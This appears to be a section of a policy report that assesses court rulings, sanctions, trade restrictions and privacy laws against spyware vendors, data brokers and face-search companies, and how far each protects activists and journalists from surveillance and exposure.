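On 26 February 2026 a Greek court convicted four people linked to Intellexa, including its founder, Tal Dilian. The charges covered hacking, misuse of personal data and violating the confidentiality of communications. According to *Spied on by governments with Israeli spyware* (Rijtano, 2026), one of the victims, the journalist Thanasis Koukakis, had waited almost five years for such a ruling.

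Rijtano calls this the first criminal conviction of its kind in Europe. The four face up to eight years in prison, but their sentences are suspended pending appeal. The court has recognized what happened to Koukakis, but an appeal could overturn the ruling. It is still unknown who ordered the surveillance.

The New York hacking cases had a similar gap, because prosecutors charged the investigator Aviram Azari but none of his clients over the hacking of climate campaigners. In Greece, the defendants were connected to the company that supplied the spyware. If the convictions are upheld, executives elsewhere would have more reason to fear prison, which a company cannot pay off as it can a fine.

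#### Poland, Spain and Hungary

Polish prosecutors are investigating the previous government's use of Pegasus, and on 1 December 2026 they announced that they had charged nine people in connection with it. *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping* (Starks, 2026) lists opposition politicians and members of Tusk's family among the alleged targets. The charges have not yet been tested in court.

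One target, the politician Krzysztof Brejza, was running an opposition election campaign when Pegasus infected his phone. Brejza told Rijtano that the operators obtained 85,000 messages covering ten years, and that national television broadcast altered versions to discredit him. A conviction could not undo that harm to the campaign.

Tusk also alleged that NSO "had full access" to the information collected in Poland. NSO did not answer requests for comment, but has long denied having such access. Tusk was a target of the spyware and is an opponent of the former government, and Starks reports no document that proves his claim. Amnesty International told Starks that NSO's internal papers show the company running the delivery servers and monitoring customers' systems. This would not prove that NSO employees read the stolen messages, but it would make it harder for the company to blame only its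 customers.

Victims in Spain and Hungary have had less success. Authorities there have refused to give them even basic information about the surveillance, citing national security.

### The end of Paragon's Italian contracts

Paragon is a rare example of a spyware vendor and a customer ending their relationship after exposure. In February 2025, within days of WhatsApp warning users, news outlets reported that Paragon had cut off its Italian government clients. Italy's intelligence-oversight committee confirmed in June that the contracts had ended.

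Paragon and the Italian government disagree about why their contracts ended. Paragon said it had offered to help determine whether anyone had used its system against the journalist Francesco Cancellato, and ended the contracts when the government did not accept. Italian officials said the decision was mutual and that they had rejected the offer because it would have exposed secret activities to a foreign company.

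Ending Paragon's contracts in Italy quickly cut off a customer. Paragon also had a commercial reason to act, since it presented itself as a more responsible alternative to NSO and had recently agreed to be sold to an American investment firm. But spying in Italy did not end, because the intelligence services could turn to other tools or vendors. The committee found that the surveillance of the migrant-rescue activists was lawful. The activists dispute this finding and have received no known compensation.

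Paragon stayed in business. In August 2025 the US immigration agency ICE lifted a hold on a $2 million contract with the company. A vendor that loses one customer can therefore keep its technology and sell to another.

### US trade restrictions and sanctions

One of the two main economic measures the United States has used against spyware companies is the Commerce Department's Entity List. Suppliers need a license to export American technology to a listed company. The department added NSO and Candiru in November 2021, and companies in the Intellexa network in July 2023. Listing makes it harder for a company to get American software, equipment and services, but does not bar it from selling spyware to other governments.

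Treasury sanctions are stricter. They freeze any property the listed people or companies have in the United States and generally bar Americans from doing business with them. In March and September 2024, the Treasury sanctioned seven people linked to Intellexa, along with several companies.

#### The case that they raised costs

After the United States put NSO on the Entity List, the company struggled with debt, and in August 2022 it cut about 100 of its roughly 700 jobs. The American defense contractor L3Harris considered buying its technology that year but dropped the idea after the White House objected. NSO's troubles also followed years of scandal and lawsuits, so they can't be attributed to the listing alone.

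NSO's later choices suggest that access to the United States still matters to it. In 2025 it confirmed that it had American investors and appointed a former US ambassador to Israel as executive chairman. CyberScoop reported that it also argued that the WhatsApp injunction would keep the US government from using its products. In June 2026 Meta, worried about a possible change of policy, urged the government to keep the restrictions. NSO was still on the Entity List then.

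The security company Recorded Future, which tracks the servers behind Intellexa's Predator spyware, saw activity fall noticeably after the March 2024 sanctions on Intellexa. By September it had found Predator servers in use again, with an extra layer to hide the customers. Rebuilding presumably cost money. But researchers had exposed many of the old servers at about the same time as the sanctions, so the exposure may have caused the drop.

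#### The case that vendors reorganized

Intellexa has many ways to adapt to controls. It operates through companies in several countries, and researchers have identified new ones in its Czech network and one in the Philippines. It sometimes markets Predator under other names, including Helios and Green Arrow, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Changing a name makes checks by suppliers and banks harder, though it does not necessarily show an attempt to evade sanctions.

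Intellexa also kept customers. Recorded Future assessed that Kazakhstan was still using Predator in August 2025, and leaked files suggested that clients in Egypt and Saudi Arabia were active. The count of 15 zero-days attributed to Intellexa is less useful for judging the sanctions, because it goes back to 2021 and includes some that predate every American measure against the company.

Candiru's case is stronger evidence that a trade restriction alone does not stop attacks. Attackers used its spyware against Al Jazeera years after the United States added the company to the Entity List. Without the listing, Candiru might have had more customers or cheaper technology, but no one has measured that.

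#### Sanctions lifted

On 30 December 2025 the Treasury removed three of the seven people from its sanctions list but kept Dilian on it. The three included Sara Hamou, who had managed Intellexa's corporate structure. US officials said the three had shown that they were separating themselves from the consortium.

Less than two months later, the Greek court convicted Hamou along with Dilian and two others. The two decisions are compatible because the court was judging past conduct, while the Treasury was considering whether the ties continued. The chance of being removed from the list can encourage people to leave a spyware company. But the Treasury did not publish the evidence behind its decision, so outsiders can't tell whether the three had left or had only changed their formal positions.

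### The European Parliament's recommendations

In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted recommendations after an inquiry into Pegasus and similar spyware. They would have helped at several points where victims' cases fail:

- An EU fund would pay legal costs.
- An independent laboratory would examine phones for free and produce evidence for courts.
- Governments would notify people they had placed under surveillance.
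- Independent bodies would get the data they needed to investigate abuses.

None of these recommendations has been implemented, according to Rijtano. Saskia Bricmont, a member of the inquiry committee, said that neither the European Commission nor the member states had followed up on them. Sophie in 't Veld, who led the committee's report, said that governments had learned there would be no consequences for abuse.

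The European Parliament's recommendations are not binding, and EU governments treat spyware as a matter of national security, over which they keep control. Many of the governments that would have to adopt stricter rules also buy the spyware or license its export.

A separate law, the European Media Freedom Act, has brought some progress. It has applied in full since August 2025, and it limits when governments may put spyware on journalists' devices and normally requires a judge's approval. The Commission had proposed it in 2022, before the inquiry finished. The Act does not give the same protection to union organizers or migrant-rights activists. People who suspect an infection still depend largely on Citizen Lab, Amnesty and small local groups to examine their phones.

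## What happened after controls on personal data were applied

Lawmakers and regulators have tried several ways to stop strangers from buying the data that locates a person. California lets residents tell hundreds of brokers to delete their records. New Jersey lets judges and police officers sue over published home addresses. The FTC has restricted what some location brokers may sell, and European authorities have fined a face-search company. Some of these measures have probably removed a lot of data, but no known study shows that any of them prevented an attack, a threat or a firing.

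Deletion and safety can come apart because a buyer needs only one surviving copy. Suppose ten websites sell an organizer's address, and each has an independent 95% chance of deleting it on request. The chance that at least one still has it is:

**1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%**

If each of ten sites has a 70% chance of deleting a person's data, there is a 97% chance that at least one will keep it. Real sites copy from one another, so their failures to delete are not independent, but data can still survive on one site after others delete it. AI agents make this problem worse because they can check ten sites for little more than it costs to check one.

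### How California's deletion platform works

California's Delete Act of 2023 created the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP), which opened to the public on 1 January 2026. The California Privacy Protection Agency, known as CalPrivacy, runs it. CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026) describes the process:

1. A resident proves that they live in California and enters details such as a name, email address and phone number. They can add a phone's advertising identifier or a car's identification number.
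2. DROP hashes these details, which means turning each one into a scrambled code. It stores only the codes.
3. Brokers download the codes, hash their own records in the same way and look for matches. Since 1 August 2026 they have had to do this at least once every 45 days.
4. A broker that finds a match has 45 days to delete everything it holds on that person, apart from exempt data, and reports the result to DROP.

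A broker that reacquires deleted data must delete it again. It must also delete anything it has inferred about the person and may not sell new information about them, according to *Deletion obligations under DROP are here!* (2026) by Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, which co-sponsored the Delete Act.

DROP makes it much faster to ask data brokers to delete personal data. In late 2025, before it opened, van Kempen, Tsudik and colleagues sent separate deletion requests to 322 registered brokers for *Let My Data Go* (2026). This took a computer-science student about 25 hours. A DROP request takes less than ten minutes and goes to twice as many companies.

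#### Results so far

More than 550,000 people had signed up for DROP by early October 2026, according to CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026). That is about 2% of California's adults. Of these users, 99% had data deleted by at least one broker, and 70% had data deleted by 100 or more. CalPrivacy describes these as results from the first three months of processing, although only about two months had passed.

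The results are encouraging, but they rely on the brokers' own reports of what they deleted. In the test by van Kempen and colleagues, the requests came from invented people. Only 97 of the 322 brokers reported a result, and about eight of those 97 said they had deleted data, although there was none to delete. Three brokers started sending marketing emails to the invented people, and one attached a sample of records about real people.

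The test could not show how brokers treat genuine requests, since there was nothing to delete and some brokers may have suspected a fake. But other studies also found poor compliance before DROP. In *Consumer Beware! Exploring Data Brokers' CCPA Compliance* (van Kempen, Bagayatkar and colleagues, 2025), a real Californian asked 454 brokers for a copy of her data or confirmation that they had none, and 43% never answered.

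*Privacy Without Remedy* (Gueorguieva, King and colleagues, 2026) found that 9% of 522 registered data brokers had published all the figures on privacy requests that the law requires. Almost two-thirds made requests harder than necessary. One company made people solve eight puzzles in a row to prove they were human.

Journalists may provide an outside check of DROP. In June 2026 The Markup's *Californians can protect their personal data with one click* (2026) asked for volunteers to help test whether brokers comply, but no results had appeared by early December. The same newsroom has changed brokers' behavior before. After it reported in 2025 that many brokers had hidden their deletion pages from search engines, much of the code that hid them disappeared, according to CalMatters (2026). Independent audits of brokers begin in 2028.

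#### Penalties

A broker that ignores DROP can be fined $200 per request for each day of delay. For a company with records on a tenth of the people who had signed up by October, the maximum would be:

**550,000 × 10% × $200 = $11 million a day**

The first published penalties were far smaller and were for other violations. ROR Partners paid $56,600 and Accurate Append $55,400 for failing to register. Background Alert agreed to shut down through 2028. A Virginia broker agreed to pay $36,400 for registering late, according to Law360's *Calif. Privacy Agency Keeps Regulatory Heat On Data Brokers*. CalPrivacy also fined LocateSmarter, an Iowa company that allegedly demanded part of people's Social Security numbers before it would stop selling their data, according to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *ICYMI* (2026).

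No fines for failing to delete data are publicly known, but this is weak evidence of compliance because brokers had until the end of October to finish their first round of deletions. The industry has asked for limited enforcement during the first year, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Steps to Address California's Intricate DROP Mandates As Data Broker Cases Grow*.

The threat of fines seems to have led more companies to register. California had 459 registered brokers in June 2025 and more than 575 in February 2026. In *CalPrivacy unpacks DROP updates on consumer participation, upcoming enforcement*, White attributes this increase to the agency's efforts. By October there were over 650 registered brokers.

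### What deletion leaves in place

The largest gap for someone hiding from a stranger is that public records are exempt from deletion. A property deed or court filing can contain a home address, and people-search sites use such records. DROP may therefore protect a tenant better than a homeowner, whose name and address are usually in county property records. Vance Boelter, who attacked the Minnesota legislators, was looking for home addresses.

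DROP also has trouble deleting location data that carries no name, because a broker that stores only advertising identifiers can't match them to an email address. In July 2026, only a third of requests included an advertising identifier or a similar number for a car or television, so the rest would leave such a broker's records untouched (Rosemblat and Andrusov, 2026, *Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP) Update*). About 16% of the brokers registered in 2025 said they collected precise locations. An organizer who adds their phone's identifier to a request, or resets it and turns off ad tracking, is better protected against these brokers.

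Many brokers are outside the system. Estimates of how many exist range from just over 1,000 to about 5,000, so California's list could cover anywhere from one in eight of them to more than half. Foreign companies that do business in California must also register, but a small one with no American office has little reason to fear a fine.

Deleting personal data doesn't remove copies that someone has already bought. A new law, SB 923, will help a little. From January 2027, ordinary businesses must delete personal data on request even if they got it from someone else, according to CalPrivacy's *California Expands Privacy Protections by Strengthening Deletion Rights* (2026). But a person has to know which business to ask, and an investigator with a private copy is unlikely to disclose it.

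The process is also slow for someone in immediate danger. A broker can wait 45 days to collect a request and take another 45 to act on it, so the data of an organizer who signs up on the day a campaign becomes public may still be for sale three months later. California lawmakers have passed a bill to shorten the cycle to 30 days. In 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stronger measure that would have banned the sale of location and other sensitive data, calling it "a step too far", according to Law360's *Calif. Governor Vetoes Broad Ban On Sensitive Data Sales*.

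A determined buyer can therefore still find most people who use DROP. The platform is more useful against someone who searches for a name only on the first site that appears.

### Paid removal services

People outside California can pay a company about $20 to $300 a year to send deletion requests for them. *Measuring the Accuracy and Effectiveness of PII Removal Services* (He, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) studied 71 people who each used one of four services (Optery, Kanary, Mozilla Monitor or Incogni) for a month. The services reported removing an average of 48.2% of the records they found.

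Many of those records were about someone else. Twenty-five participants checked what their service had found, and recognized themselves in only 41.1% of the records. Another 30.7% were about other people, and they could not tell about the rest. If the services removed right and wrong records at the same rate, only about a fifth of what they found was both about the customer and gone after a month:

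**41.1% × 48.2% ≈ 20%**

Most participants were students, who may have left fewer traces than older people. A month is also short, and some requests were still in progress. But an earlier Consumer Reports test, which He and colleagues cite, also had disappointing results. The services removed 35% of records, while requests made by hand removed 70%.

A service that lists more brokers does not necessarily perform better. Kanary claimed to cover 317 brokers, more than the other three, but found an average of 14.6 records per person. Customers also have to give these companies their name, email address and at least their city, and the chief executive of one, Onerep, turned out to have ties to people-search sites. A threatened organizer with a few free hours may get better results by writing to the largest people-search sites personally than by subscribing, though neither method removes public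 records.

### Daniel's Law and its limits

New Jersey went further than California, but only for a small group of people. In July 2020 a lawyer with a grudge against the federal judge Esther Salas went to her home, killed her 20-year-old son, Daniel Anderl, and wounded her husband. The state passed Daniel's Law that November. It covers current and former judges, prosecutors, police officers and child-protection investigators, along with close relatives who live with them. They can have their addresses removed from many public records, and can tell anyone who publishes their address or unlisted phone number to take it down within ten business days.

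The law has a powerful means of enforcement. Since 2023 a covered person can transfer the right to sue to someone else, and courts must award at least $1,000 per violation. A company called Atlas Data Privacy collected claims from about 19,000 people and filed more than 100 lawsuits in early 2024. Against a single broker that ignored every request, the minimum would be:

**19,000 × $1,000 = $19 million**

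Californians can't bring such suits over DROP. They can only complain to the agency.

#### The brokers' and publishers' objections

The brokers argue that Daniel's Law violates the First Amendment because it punishes them for publishing true information that is often already public. They also object that Atlas made the deadline hard to meet by sending them thousands of requests within days, and that Atlas stood to gain financially if they missed it.

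Federal judge Harvey Bartle refused to dismiss the lawsuits in November 2024. He held that protecting officials from violence justified the restriction, and read the law as applying only to companies that were at least negligent. The brokers appealed. After a hearing in July 2025, the appeals court asked New Jersey's Supreme Court what state of mind the law requires. The constitutional question was still open at the end of that year. By then, a federal judge in West Virginia had struck down that state's version of the law.

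The law also affects journalists. Charlie Kratovil, who edits a local news site in New Brunswick, learned from public records that the city's police director lived about two hours' drive away. He wanted to publish the address as proof. In June 2025 New Jersey's Supreme Court ruled that he could report the town but not the exact address. This let him tell the story, though readers had to trust him on the details. Activists could be on either side of such a dispute, because they may need to hide their own addresses and also to publish facts about powerful people.

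#### Protection for activists

Organizers at an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey can't use Daniel's Law, no matter how serious the threats against them are. AB 2624, a California law signed in August 2026, is unusual in giving similar protection to people in civil society. It opens the state's Safe at Home program to people who give immigrants legal aid, counseling or other help. Starting in 2027, they can keep their addresses out of public records, according to the Times of San Diego.

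The law also bans posting these people's personal information or pictures online with intent to incite imminent violence or make them reasonably fear for their safety, according to Deseret News (2026). Critics say it will inhibit reporters and shield people who defraud the government. Late amendments narrowed the law, which could make it harder to challenge in court, according to the Daily Journal's *Newsom signs immigration-worker privacy bill, setting up First Amendment fight* (2026).

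| | DROP | Daniel's Law | AB 2624 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Any California resident | Certain officials and their families | People who help immigrants in California |
| Does it reach public records? | No | Yes, many of them | Yes |
| Can a union organizer use it? | Yes | No | Only one who also does this work |

The protection that covers the most people is therefore the weakest. Legislators have a reason to keep stronger protections narrow, since a narrow rule is easier to defend against a free-speech challenge and hides fewer records that journalists, lenders and voters use. But the lists of protected occupations reflect which groups lawmakers noticed, and an unlisted tenant organizer may face more danger than a retired prosecutor. A program that admitted anyone with evidence of a threat would avoid this problem, but frightened people would have to prove their case to an official.

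No one has published a count of threats or attacks against covered officials before and after Daniel's Law. Even where the law works perfectly, an attacker can follow a judge home from the courthouse or ask a neighbor, and can just as easily follow an activist who speaks at public meetings.

### Federal orders against location brokers

The FTC has acted against individual companies instead of writing a general rule. In January 2024 it announced its first ban on selling sensitive location data, in a settlement with the broker X-Mode Social and its successor, Outlogic. Settlements with Gravy Analytics and Mobilewalla became final a year later.

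The Mobilewalla order is the most relevant to organizers. It bars the company from selling data about visits to sensitive places, including union offices, health clinics, religious buildings and political gatherings. Mobilewalla can no longer keep data from advertising auctions for any purpose other than taking part in them. This would have blocked both its reported attempt to track union organizers and its report on the 2020 protesters.

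The orders still let brokers sell data on much of a person's routine. A broker can remove every visit to a union office but keep the records of nights at home and days at work, which are often enough to identify someone. The Gravy order also makes exceptions for national security and law enforcement, so it restricts private clients more than states.

Old copies are a problem here too. The FTC's order required Gravy to delete its past location data and tell recent customers that the FTC wanted their copies deleted or made harmless, but it does not bind those customers. In January 2025, days before the order became final, a hacker published a sample of data stolen from Gravy, and no order can delete the tens of millions of location points it contained.

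There is little evidence of compliance. The companies must report to the FTC, but no outsider is known to have tried to buy the banned data from them since the orders. Although they paid no fines in these settlements, a violation of a final order can cost more than $50,000, which gives them a reason to obey only if someone is likely to notice. Competitors not under an order can keep selling, so a determined buyer can go to them instead. Discover-Tech was still collecting bidding data more than a year after the Mobilewalla order.

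### Face-search companies

Fines have done little to stop Clearview AI, an American company that has copied billions of photos from the internet so that clients can search them by face. Data-protection authorities in Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022, and France added €5.2 million in 2023 because it had not complied. The Netherlands imposed a fine of €30.5 million in 2024. Together these come to:

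**€20m + €20m + €20m + €5.2m + €30.5m = €95.7 million**

Clearview has no office in the European Union and argues that EU law does not apply to it. The Austrian privacy group noyb says the company has ignored the EU fines, and in October 2025 it filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers. The Dutch authority has also considered holding directors personally responsible. Managers who travel to Europe might take the threat of personal penalties more seriously than fines against the company.

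Britain's data-protection regulator fined Clearview £7.5 million in 2022. A tribunal canceled the fine the next year because the company's clients were foreign law-enforcement bodies, but a higher tribunal overturned that decision in October 2025.

A lawsuit in Illinois did more for activists than any of these fines. The state's biometric privacy law lets people sue companies that collect their face data without consent. To settle a case brought by the American Civil Liberties Union, Clearview agreed in 2022 to stop selling access to its face database to most private companies and individuals across the United States. An employer that wants to identify people at a picket line has therefore lost one legal supplier. Police outside Illinois can still use the database.

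That employer can instead use PimEyes, the search engine used in the I-XRAY demonstration. PimEyes sells subscriptions to the public. Under its rules, customers may search only for their own faces, but it has no reliable way to check whether they comply. The data-protection authority of the German state of Baden-Württemberg opened proceedings against PimEyes in December 2022, but the company had already moved from Poland to the Seychelles, and no fine is known to have followed. People can ask PimEyes to hide their faces from its results, but they have to send it a photo and a copy of an identity document.

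Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that build face databases by copying pictures indiscriminately from the internet. Like the fines, the ban is hard to enforce against a company with no staff or property in Europe, so a stranger with one clear photo of an activist can still use it to search for the activist's name.
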